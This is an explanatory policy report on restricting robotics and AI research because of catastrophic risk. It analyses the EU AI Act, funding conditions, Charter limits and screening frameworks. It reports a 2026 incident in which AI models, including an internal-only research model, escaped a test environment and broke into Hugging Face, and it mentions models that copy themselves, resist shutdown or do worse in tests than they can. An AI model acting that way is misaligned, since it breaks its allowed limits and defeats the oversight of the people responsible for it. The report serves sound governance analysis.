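# Which robotics and AI research to ban or regulate because of catastrophic risk, and how to decide

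## What restricting research means and how the question arose

Governments have long banned or licensed work that could kill on a large scale, such as work on nuclear and biological weapons. Research in robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to restrict because universities and companies do most of it for ordinary purposes, and the dangerous part may be a small piece of a useful project. A regulator has to decide which research to stop, which to allow under conditions and which to leave alone, usually before anyone has been harmed. People who argue about "banning AI research" often have different activities and rules in mind, so the terms need to be defined first.

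### The stages of research

In a hypothetical robot chemist project, two university researchers develop a method for a program to choose its next chemistry experiment from the results of the last few. They publish a proof and some simulations. This is basic research. A funder can attach terms to the grant and a journal can refuse the paper, but there is no plant to inspect, and an authority that wanted to stop the work would have to police what two people think about and write down.

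A company then hires one of them, rents computing power, trains a model on several million published reactions and connects it to pumps and robot arms. The project is now in development and has an address, a budget and suppliers. An authority can require a licence for the laboratory, order the company to keep recipes for nerve agents out of the training data, or control the sale of certain chemicals.

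The next stage is internal testing and use. Engineers try to make the machine produce compounds that it should refuse to make, and once they are satisfied, the company runs it overnight on the company's own drug programme. Rules for products may not apply because the company has not sold the machine to anyone, even though it is already making chemicals unattended. The rules that fit this stage govern conduct. They require tests, containment, a person on duty and accident reports, and they give inspectors the power to halt the work.

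At release, the company sells the machine or publishes the model. A government can then require approval before sale and checks on customers, impose liability, or order a recall. A recall works for robot arms but not for a model file that ten thousand people have downloaded.

The research stage is everything before release: theory, experiments, training, internal testing and internal use. These activities overlap more in real projects than in the robot chemist example, and a company may still be training a system that its staff already use. The stage includes internal use because a system can do damage before anyone sells it. In some research, the experiment itself is dangerous, as Parson (2007) observed of particle colliders in *The Big One*, where the investigation creates the risk regardless of how anyone later uses the knowledge.

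Research on the robot chemist is also dual-use, meaning that it has a legitimate purpose but someone could use its results to cause serious harm, in this case by using a machine that finds new medicines to find new poisons.

### Four kinds of restriction

A prohibition, or ban, forbids an activity indefinitely. A moratorium, or pause, forbids it until a set date or until a stated condition is met. A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before starting the work, and an authority can refuse, limit or withdraw it. A funding condition restricts what public research money may pay for and does not apply to privately funded work.

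A parliament could apply all four restrictions to the robot chemist. It might ban the automated synthesis of nerve agents, pause unattended operation until there is a reliable safety test, and license every laboratory that connects a model to synthesis equipment. A funding condition would apply to the two university researchers but not to the company. A measure called a pause is in practice a ban if nobody can meet the condition for ending it.

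### Hazard, risk and the meaning of "catastrophic"

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Risk depends on both how likely the harm is and how large it would be. A flask of nerve agent is the same hazard in a guarded vault as on a crowded bus, but the risk is much greater on the bus.

The simplest way to combine the likelihood and size of a harm is to multiply them. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) calculates that a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths then counts the same as 100 certain deaths. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing the entire human population counts the same as more than 700,000 certain deaths, so even remote dangers can deserve attention.

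Johnson, a law professor, used the arithmetic to expose an inconsistency in American practice. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act against a private firm over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Yet in 2000 a government laboratory at Brookhaven started a particle collider after one risk model had put a ceiling of one in 10,000 on the chance of creating a particle that might, in theory, destroy the Earth. The scientists who assessed the collider's safety later lowered that ceiling to one in 100,000. The comparison is a little unfair to the laboratory, because a ceiling from a single model is not a best estimate, and Parson reports that most experts consider the disaster vanishingly unlikely. The double standard is still striking, because the laboratory went ahead without a ceiling anywhere near one in a million.

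Writers disagree widely about how bad an event must be to count as "catastrophic". Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge and the author of *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), reserved the word for events that threaten the survival of humanity or of all life on Earth. Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, pointed out that this definition excludes the influenza of 1918, which killed 20 to 40 million people. Parson would set the threshold at the destruction of advanced civilisation, even if some people survive. Johnson sets a much lower threshold, the death of millions or a permanent change to the planet, because at that scale no award of damages can make the person responsible bear the cost.

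The choice of threshold changes which research comes under review. An engineered germ that killed 30 million people would count as a catastrophe under Johnson's definition but not under Posner's. Parson found that Posner departed from his own threshold when discussing climate change, where he counted a 20 per cent loss of world economic output as a catastrophe. The lower threshold is better for a regulator because, as Parson argues, the largest expected losses from some risks may come from middling disasters, which do less damage than extinction but are much more likely. In this report, research therefore has catastrophic potential if there is a credible route from it to mass death, or to irreversible harm on a comparable scale. This definition doesn't set a minimum number of deaths, though a statute would probably have to.

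### Why research is harder to govern than products

Nobody can recall published research results the way a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the standard explanation in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000): ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining, and anyone can copy them. "Once they are out, they are out," he wrote. A rule on research therefore has to work before publication, when the authority knows least about what it is regulating.

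Research is hard to judge in advance because it can have uses that nobody foresaw. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, replying to Joy in MIT Technology Review, recalled that engineers designed radar for war but it became essential to air transport, and that research on nuclear weapons led to nuclear medicine. He added that people cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so judging a technology in advance is hopeless. This is a good reason to be wary of banning a whole field because of a forecast. It does not show that the research that goes ahead is safe, though, because the harms of a discovery are just as unpredictable as its benefits.

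Some research is nonetheless much easier to control than other research, mostly because of the equipment it needs. Parson thought it feasible to restrict collider physics because a collider costs so much that the state pays for it, and the state can refuse. He thought it close to impossible to control knowledge of how to engineer a pathogen, because the skills and tools are cheap, widespread and closely tied to medicine. Work on the most capable AI models has features of both. Training one takes a very large data centre, which is hard to hide, but the finished model is a file that can be easily copied.

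A product normally has a maker and a separate regulator, but Johnson found that when US government agencies run experiments themselves, the agency often decides alone whether the risk is acceptable. Sovereign immunity blocks most lawsuits against the federal government. The statute that lifts it for accidents exempts discretionary decisions, such as whether an experimental programme is too dangerous, and provides only for compensation after the event. Courts could in principle review such decisions under the general law on administrative procedure, but that law does not clearly provide for it, and they tend not to. Johnson drew on psychology and economics to argue that agency scientists are likely to misjudge the risks of their own projects. The same concern applies to a company that tests its own AI system, since it has at least as much reason to find the system safe.

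### How the question arose

Scientists faced a version of this problem in 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller had calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Joy, a revised calculation lowered the estimated chance of destroying the world to three in a million, and Teller later said that he could rule it out. The physicists on the project weighed the danger among themselves and went ahead with the test.

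Joy brought the question to robotics and AI with an essay in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. He was worried about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics, which he thought differed from twentieth-century weapons in two ways. First, nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the new technologies, so small groups or individuals could do it. Second, the products might copy themselves, so a robot or organism, unlike a bomb, could multiply beyond anyone's control.

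Joy rejected settling other planets as an answer because it would leave most people behind. He also rejected defensive shields because he thought they would be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. For example, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed an artificial immune system for the biosphere, which might attack the biosphere itself. The remaining option was what Joy called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which was based on the reasoning that such weapons are hard to create but easy for others to copy.

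Joy acknowledged that this would be hard to enforce. Inspectors would have to look inside commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would intrude on privacy and expose trade secrets. Scientists would need a code of ethics and the courage to report colleagues. Joy named three enormous fields and argued that some of the work in them should stop, but he did not specify which work.

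The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, disagreed with him about how much research to give up. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real and that some relinquishment was right. But he argued that a government could not cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single programme, because it results from a trend towards smaller parts across all technology, in countless projects with different aims. He also argued that abandoning a broad field would mean giving up treatments for cancer and other diseases, and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

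Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead of broad bans. One of his examples was a proposal by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should not build physical things able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions for copying. Each replicator would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Both rules would ban a dangerous property without restricting the rest of the field. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical defences and police surveillance.

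Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that such defences can keep up. He estimated that the damage from viruses and similar programs was less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He conceded that computer viruses do not usually kill, but argued that people would respond far more vigorously to something that did. The analogy is still weaker than he suggested, because engineers built up antivirus defences through years of attacks that almost everyone survived, and a pathogen or a replicating machine might not give people the same chance to learn.

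Other critics thought that no version of Joy's plan could work. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More observed that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect, and asked how they would watch every company and hidden group in the world. He thought voluntary restraint was a fantasy, and that coercion would make the plan frightening as well as unrealistic.

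Neither Joy nor Kurzweil resolved how to enforce a narrow ban. Joy noted that a ban becomes harder to verify as the forbidden work comes to resemble permitted work. Kurzweil's narrow rules would deprive society of much less than a ban on a whole field, but they would require more inspection, because the same laboratory could do both permitted and forbidden work and inspectors would have to tell them apart.

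Posner's 2004 book turned the argument towards institutions. He concentrated on four dangers: asteroid impact, a collider accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. The book also mentions superintelligent machines, but Parson records that Posner quickly set them aside because they needed decades of further science. In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* he wrote that the necessary measures "cannot be left to scientists", and he complained that the law was contributing little.

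Posner proposed official review of dangerous research, but accounts differ on how strong that review would be. According to Rosen's *Risky Business* (2004), he wanted a "science court" of experts to examine hazardous government projects, and a federal board with power to forbid any research that posed an "undue risk" to human survival. Wiener lists a catastrophe-risk review for new science projects among the book's proposals. The Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* mentions only a permanent body of experts to inform public debate. These may be separate parts of one package, but a board that can stop a project has far more power than a panel that can only comment on it.

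Rosen, also a law professor, objected to the whole approach. He argued that disputes over risk are about values, so politicians answerable to voters should settle them, and experts with invented probabilities have no special claim to do so. Johnson later proposed generalist judges instead, because they have no stake in the experiment. In a more recent proposal, the legal scholar Livermore identifies procedure as the weakness. Cost-benefit review of US regulation almost always begins only when an agency proposes a rule, so a danger that no agency has moved to regulate can go without any analysis.

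In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a European agency for robotics and AI to be considered. In 2025 campaigners published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

### The order of the decision

A regulator facing such demands does best to start with existing law, since some of the research may already be illegal and some may be exempt. The regulator can then screen research areas for catastrophic potential and estimate the risk in those that remain. Because that estimate will be poor, the regulator must decide whether to act before the evidence is conclusive. Earlier restrictions on research offer some guide to which kinds of rule have held, and the regulator should consider them before choosing between a ban, a pause, a licence and something lighter. Three areas need the full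 procedure: autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention; research towards superintelligence; and AI for biology and cyber operations. These assessments have to come before any judgement on whether the European Union needs a dedicated agency, what powers it could lawfully hold and what it would need to function.

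## Finding what European law already forbids, regulates and exempts

The European Union's main law on AI is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state. The EU has amended it once, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act follows the model of product-safety law, so almost all of its rules start to apply when someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Most research happens before that. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments did not change the research exclusions.

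### Prohibited practices

Article 5 of the amended Act contains ten prohibitions. It bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, exploit people's age, disability or social situation, score people on their social behaviour, or predict crimes from profiling alone. It also bans building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, inferring emotions at work or school, and using biometric data to deduce traits such as race or religion. With some exceptions, police may not use live biometric scanning to identify people in public places. The amendments added bans on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

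None of these bans concerns mass death or the loss of control over an AI system. They also apply only to selling or using a system, so a laboratory could train one to manipulate people, test it on simulated victims and publish the results without breaching Article 5.

The two new bans come closest to governing development. A company breaks them if it sells a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and whose design or training makes the forbidden images a foreseeable and reproducible result. An authority would therefore have to examine how the company trained the system, but only once it was on the market or in service. Legislators could borrow this wording for a rule about catastrophic capabilities, because it doesn't require proof that the developer meant any harm.

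### The exclusions for research and for the military

Two provisions of the EU AI Act exempt research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models built specifically, and used only, for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it reaches the market or enters service. Recital 25, in the Act's preamble, justifies both exclusions by the need to respect the freedom of science.

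In the robot chemist project, Article 2(8) exempts the university researchers' theory, the company's training run and the engineers' attempts to make the machine produce forbidden compounds. The exemption probably ends when the company runs the machine overnight on its own drug programme, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The company might then argue that drug discovery is scientific research under Article 2(6). Even if it lost that argument, it would face few extra duties, because the Act's heavier duties apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and the safety parts of certain products, and chemical synthesis is not listed.

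Article 2(8) still requires researchers to obey the rest of EU law, including rules on data protection, chemicals and safety at work. Every member state has also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids developing chemical weapons by any method. The company would therefore break existing law if it set out to make a chemical weapon, but it is much less clear which law would stop it from building a machine for good reasons that could also make one.

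The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company can also test under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox", which every member state must have in operation by August 2027, alone or jointly. If testing there reveals a serious risk that nobody can reduce, the authority may suspend the work before the system is released. However, joining a sandbox is voluntary, and a developer with something to hide is unlikely to apply.

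Academics can lose the protection of the exclusions more easily than they may expect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that researchers routinely publish models and code alongside their papers, which the Act's drafters failed to take into account. Article 2(12) exempts most open-source systems, but not those that are high-risk or fall under Article 5. A doctoral student who uploads a small program could therefore have clearer legal duties than a company that does not release a far more capable model.

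The military exclusion in Article 2(3) is broader. The Act does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private firm. Navigation software made only for an attack drone is therefore exempt, but it loses the exemption if the maker also sells it to farmers. The exclusion mentions systems but not general-purpose models, so a company that licenses a commercial model to an army presumably still has its duties under the Act for that model. Autonomous weapons fall outside the Act, and the EU's main restraint on them is a limit on what its defence fund may finance.

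### Duties on the most capable models

The Act deals most directly with large-scale harm in its rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. It uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm arising from the most capable of these models. Article 51 classes a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations with decimal numbers).

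A common estimate of the number of training operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would need 6 × 2×10^11 × 10^13, or 1.2×10^25 operations, just over the threshold of 10^25. Ten thousand chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

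The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will be met. The developer may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without a notification, even if the model is below the compute threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and attack. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

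Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still prove by other means that it meets its legal duties.

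This notification system is much weaker than a licence, because a developer tells the Commission about the model and carries on without waiting for permission. The duties also don't cover specialised models, because the Act defines systemic risk as a property of general-purpose ones. The robot chemist's model, trained only on chemical reactions, would be exempt from these duties however dangerous it became. The compute threshold is also a rough guide to danger, since better methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations. The Act obliges the Commission to adjust it when technical progress makes that necessary.

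### Models still in training

Several provisions suggest that these duties do not apply during training. Article 2(8) excludes development before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Recital 97 states that the obligations apply once a model is on the market.

Other provisions make little sense unless the duties start earlier. A developer must notify the Commission when it learns that a model *will* cross the threshold. According to Recital 112, developers can know this before training ends because they reserve computing power in advance. Article 55 covers risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Signatories to the code of practice commit to assess risks throughout the model's life and to continue development only if they judge the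 risks acceptable. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, also said in October 2026 that the rules cover the life cycle of models. However, she was defending the Act against the charge that it could not keep up, and her statement does not bind a court.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) removes much of the conflict. It is an unreviewed preprint by a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Pistillo separates the duties a developer has before releasing a model that the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers a model that is never released. On this view, a company training a model for the European market must deal with the risks during training, but a company with no plan to release its model can argue,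 with good support in the Act's text, that it has no duties yet.

When the duties start therefore depends on the company's plans, which it can change and outsiders can rarely check. The most dangerous training run might well be one the developer regards as a pure experiment.

### Models used only inside the company

The law is even less settled when a company finishes a model and lets only its own staff use it, mainly because the Act's wording differs for systems and models. The Act applies to anyone who places an AI *system* on the market or puts it into service, and putting into service includes a company's own use. For general-purpose *models*, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market. The drafters evidently knew how to include internal use, so one can argue that they left it out for models on purpose.

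Pistillo's best reply is that a model can do little useful work inside a company without surrounding software, access to files and permission to run programs, which together make it a system. Under Recital 97, a company's model counts as being on the market when the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The Commission's guidelines also list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would perversely regulate weak models inside companies and exempt the strongest ones.

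But Recital 97 also contains the most serious obstacle to this view, in a passage that Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The passage exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and when nobody's rights are affected. This would cover a model that sorts the office post, but probably not one that writes much of the code for the company's next product, because it is hard to call that work inessential. Both sides are also relying on a recital to settle a question that Article 2(1)(a) leaves open, and EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles.

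A company might instead claim the exemption for scientific research if it uses a model to improve other models. Pistillo looks for a boundary in the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which distinguishes scientific research, done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at developing products. By analogy, training a small model to study deception would be scientific research, and building a system to speed up the company's training would be product development. The analogy helps with clear cases like these but is less useful for those in between, because nobody knows in advance which findings will end up in a product and because, as Pistillo notes, some pure science, such as the work at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, is done on an enormous scale. EU data protection law, by contrast, defines scientific research broadly, including privately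 funded work and technological development.

Location may matter more than any of this. The definitions refer to use "in the Union" and supply "on the Union market", so the Act could apply to an American company whose staff in Paris use an internal model. If all the users are in California, the Act can apply only through Article 2(1)(c), which covers cases where people in the EU use a system's output. That provision again refers to systems, not models, and a company can avoid it by keeping the output outside the EU.

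In July 2026, models belonging to the American developer OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, recounts the finding in OpenAI's technical report that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role, and warns companies not to assume that the EU AI Act exempts whatever they keep in-house. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

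The case for reporting was probably stronger because OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, also took part, according to Stan. If the internal model had acted alone, the duty to report would have depended on the unsettled arguments above. The Act's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A model that escapes but is caught before it does damage does not clearly meet this definition, though a regulator would learn most from that kind of near miss.

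On the most defensible reading, the Act covers an internal model when staff in the EU use it, as part of a system, for work that matters to the company's products. It probably does not cover a model that stays outside the EU and never goes on sale. The code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, but companies would normally use that ability internally, where it is least clear that the Act applies.

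### Funding conditions in Horizon Europe

The EU also restricts research through funding conditions. Article 18 of the regulation for Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, excludes three fields from funding: human cloning for reproduction, changes to the human genome that children could inherit, and the creation of human embryos solely for research or to obtain stem cells. The rule on heritable changes exempts research on treating cancer of the testicles or ovaries, since that treatment might alter inherited genes as a side effect.

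These exclusions are narrow and depend largely on purpose. A team may still apply for money to study human embryonic stem cells, subject to an ethics review and the law of the country where it works. The programme does not fund work in a member state that forbids it. The Commission can reject a proposal on ethical grounds or end a running grant, so it keeps some control over the work after approving it.

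The restriction applies only to EU funding. Scientists in Belgium, for example, may still use national or private funds to create embryos for research under certain conditions. Reproductive cloning is different because Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits it.

A similar clause for AI could prohibit grants for research such as systems that retrain themselves without human approval. It would be quick to adopt and would influence what universities work on, but it would hardly affect the companies that train the most capable models with their own money.

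### A research ban under the Charter

A ban would reach those companies, but it would have to comply with the Charter, which binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Article 13 provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and protects academic freedom. The EU's Court of Justice enforced it in 2020, when it ruled that Hungary's conditions for foreign universities, which had driven Central European University's teaching out of Budapest, breached the article.

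Article 52(1) allows a restriction on this freedom if the law provides for it, it leaves the essence of the right intact, and it is a necessary and proportionate way to serve a recognised public interest or protect the rights of others. An EU ban on developing and testing laboratories in which an AI system synthesises chemicals without a person approving each experiment would have to meet these conditions.

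The imagined ban would have a clear basis in law if it defined "synthesises" and "approving" well enough for a chemist to know what is illegal. It would leave the essence of scientific freedom intact, because researchers could still study automated chemistry, publish on it and run an automated laboratory with a person in charge. A ban on publishing anything about the subject would be much harder to defend. Preventing mass poisoning is a legitimate aim, and the ban would help to achieve it, though less so if a European company could order the same work from a laboratory abroad.

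To decide whether the ban is necessary, a court would ask whether a milder rule could protect the public about as well. The EU could require a lock that stops the machine from making listed poisons, and a licence for laboratories that hold the ingredients. Most automated chemistry has nothing to do with poisons, so the ban would slow the search for medicines to prevent a small fraction of possible experiments. The ban would probably fail unless there was evidence that engineers could regularly defeat such locks.

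The Court of Justice usually gives the EU legislature wide discretion on complex technical questions. It reviews laws more closely when they seriously interfere with a fundamental right. In 2014, for example, it struck down an EU directive that made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications.

A narrower ban would have a much better chance if it covered only the unattended synthesis of chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes the nerve agents sarin and VX, and exempted authorised medical and protective research. It would prevent little legitimate work and address a specific, well-documented danger. The Charter therefore comes close to requiring the narrow bans that Kurzweil prefers.

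### The gaps in existing law

| Activity | Main rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a method in theory and publishing it | Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes the research; Article 13 of the Charter protects it | Publishing usable code can bring the Act into play, but dangerous ideas alone do not |
| Training a general-purpose model for the EU market | Developer must notify above 10^25 operations and address systemic risk | No permission needed before training |
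| Training a model with no plan to release it | Article 2(8) probably excludes it | No clear duty to notify, test or report |
| Using a model only inside the company, in the EU | Probably covered if it is part of a system and matters to the company's products | Recital 97 may exempt it; the scope is unsettled |
| Using a model only inside the company, outside the EU | Covered at most where people in the EU use a system's output | Most other internal use is beyond the Act's reach |
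| Building a specialised model for chemistry or biology | General law on chemicals, weapons and safety at work | No systemic-risk duties, however dangerous the model |
| Running an AI system solely for scientific research | Article 2(6) excludes it | No definition separates scientific research from product development |
| Developing AI exclusively for military use | Article 2(3) excludes it | No limits under the Act; EU defence funding has its own conditions |
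| Reproductive cloning, heritable genome changes and making embryos for research | Horizon Europe will not fund them | The funding rule does not touch private or national money |

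## Screening research areas for catastrophic potential

Much of the research that European law does not regulate is harmless, so a gap in the law is not in itself a reason to restrict anything. Robotics and AI include many thousands of projects, and a regulator needs a quick way to narrow them to a short list of areas that deserve a full risk estimate.

### What a rule should control

A regulator who wants to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, such as a robot chemist that makes nerve agents, can restrict a field of research, a method, an application, a capability or an input like computing power. Each of these restrictions covers some harmless work and misses some dangerous work.

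A rule covering the whole field of AI for chemistry would also stop the use of AI to search for new antibiotics. It would not cover a general-purpose model that learned chemistry from textbooks, because the model's developer does not work in chemistry.

A rule against a method might forbid programs that choose their next experiment based on recent results. But this could also restrict paint and battery companies that use the same technique, and someone determined to make a poison could find another. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, addressed a similar problem when it reviewed the rules on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It concluded that reviewers should consider whether the work could produce such a pathogen, rather than the experimental method (NSABB, 2023).

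A rule about applications would forbid using the machine to make weapons. Most of the AI Act works in a similar way. Such a rule would not restrict chemists who use the machine for legitimate work, but it would take effect only after the research has produced the machine, and it would do little about a developer who has no particular use in mind.

A rule based on capability would cover any system that can make a listed nerve agent without human help. It fits the danger best because it covers both specialised machines and general-purpose models. But someone has to build a system before anyone can test it, and a model may do worse in a test than it could in real use.

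The test also has to measure the relevant capability. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. It suggested perplexity as the nearest thing to an "IQ" score for models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. OpenAI would combine it with other tests, which is necessary because a good general score does not show whether a model can make sarin.

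Developers know before training starts how much computing power a model will need, which is a great advantage for screening. But a limit on computing power catches large models with no dangerous skills and misses small ones trained on data that teaches dangerous skills. The limit also becomes less effective over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 1.1×10^24 in two years at the slow rate and about 2.8×10^21 at the fast one. Finally, the limit applies only to training, and Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few.

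Under the most workable rule, the law would define the danger by capability, and the regulator would use inputs to find the projects worth testing. Article 51 of the AI Act already does roughly this for general-purpose models. For robot chemists, the input to watch might be orders for certain chemicals, since the model itself could be quite small.

### Lists and criteria in existing screens

The simplest screen is a list. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" in biology, including ones that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. US policies of 2012 and 2014 cover only research that involves at least one of 15 agents and toxins and falls into at least one of seven categories of experiment, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the US health department's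 preparedness office.

Research that matches both lists must also meet the definition in the Federal Register (2014). Reviewers must be able to reasonably anticipate that the work will yield something others could directly misapply. The word "directly" excludes most basic biology, which might contribute to a weapon only after many further discoveries.

A biologist could check the two lists in minutes, but they omitted some dangerous pathogens. The coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS were not among the 15 agents, so a laboratory could try to make one of them more transmissible without triggering these policies. Universities could review such work themselves, but ASPR notes that the federal government would not oversee these extra reviews.

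The U.S. Government's May 2024 policy divides research into two categories, each with its own biological agents, experimental outcomes and risk assessment. It puts more weight on results. For example, Temple University's *DURC Experimental Outcomes of Concern* describes the concern about transmissibility as the risk of creating a pathogen that spreads more efficiently than the natural one. A 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace the policy.

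Companies that develop AI have no such settled list of experiments, and OpenAI starts from criteria instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely:

- Someone can describe a plausible chain of causes from the AI capability to the harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
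- The harm is new, in the sense that nobody could cause it on that scale or at that cost with the tools available in about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could remedy it.

OpenAI finds that three areas meet the criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, it sets a "High" threshold, at which a model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, at which a model needs them during development. A model reaches one of the Critical thresholds in biology if it can run the whole process of making a biological threat through laboratory equipment without human intervention. Such a model would closely resemble the robot chemist.

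Requiring that a risk be measurable is sensible for a company deciding what to test but works poorly for a regulator, because a risk can be serious even if nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI puts capabilities that fail its conditions into "research categories", which it studies without setting the same thresholds. These categories include help with nuclear weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable risks.

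The 2025 version also stopped tracking persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the update as a whole. Manipulation usually works gradually, so it is a poor fit for the condition that harm be immediate or irremediable. But people who have been manipulated may resist any attempt to undo it.

The EU keeps manipulation in. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose expert working groups Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

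- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

OpenAI now uses both lists, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 has risk tiers for the same four risks as the Code.

Signatories to the Code must also look for risks beyond the four, drawing on examples that range from major accidents to economic security. The Code treats a risk as more serious if the harm could arrive faster than anyone can respond, set off further harms, or be hard or impossible to reverse, or if a few people could cause a disproportionate amount of it. It also lists the balance between attack and defence as a source of risk. These are better criteria for a regulator than measurability, but the Code sets no thresholds for them, so a company could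 keep or drop almost any risk depending on how cautious it is. The Code also applies only to general-purpose models, which leaves out most robots and weapons.

Barnett's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" AI system includes indirect danger. A system qualifies if it can directly cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to develop a system that does, or if someone could modify it to do either. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

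A model that only writes excellent AI software would look harmless under a narrower definition, even if its main effect was to produce a dangerous successor within months. Barnett's definition covers such a model, but nearly any open model that is good at programming could help AI developers after some retraining. The definition therefore covers a handful of systems or hundreds, depending on how one reads "substantially". Barnett wants governments to act before any such system exists, by preventing its training, because it is so hard to verify afterwards that every copy has been deleted.

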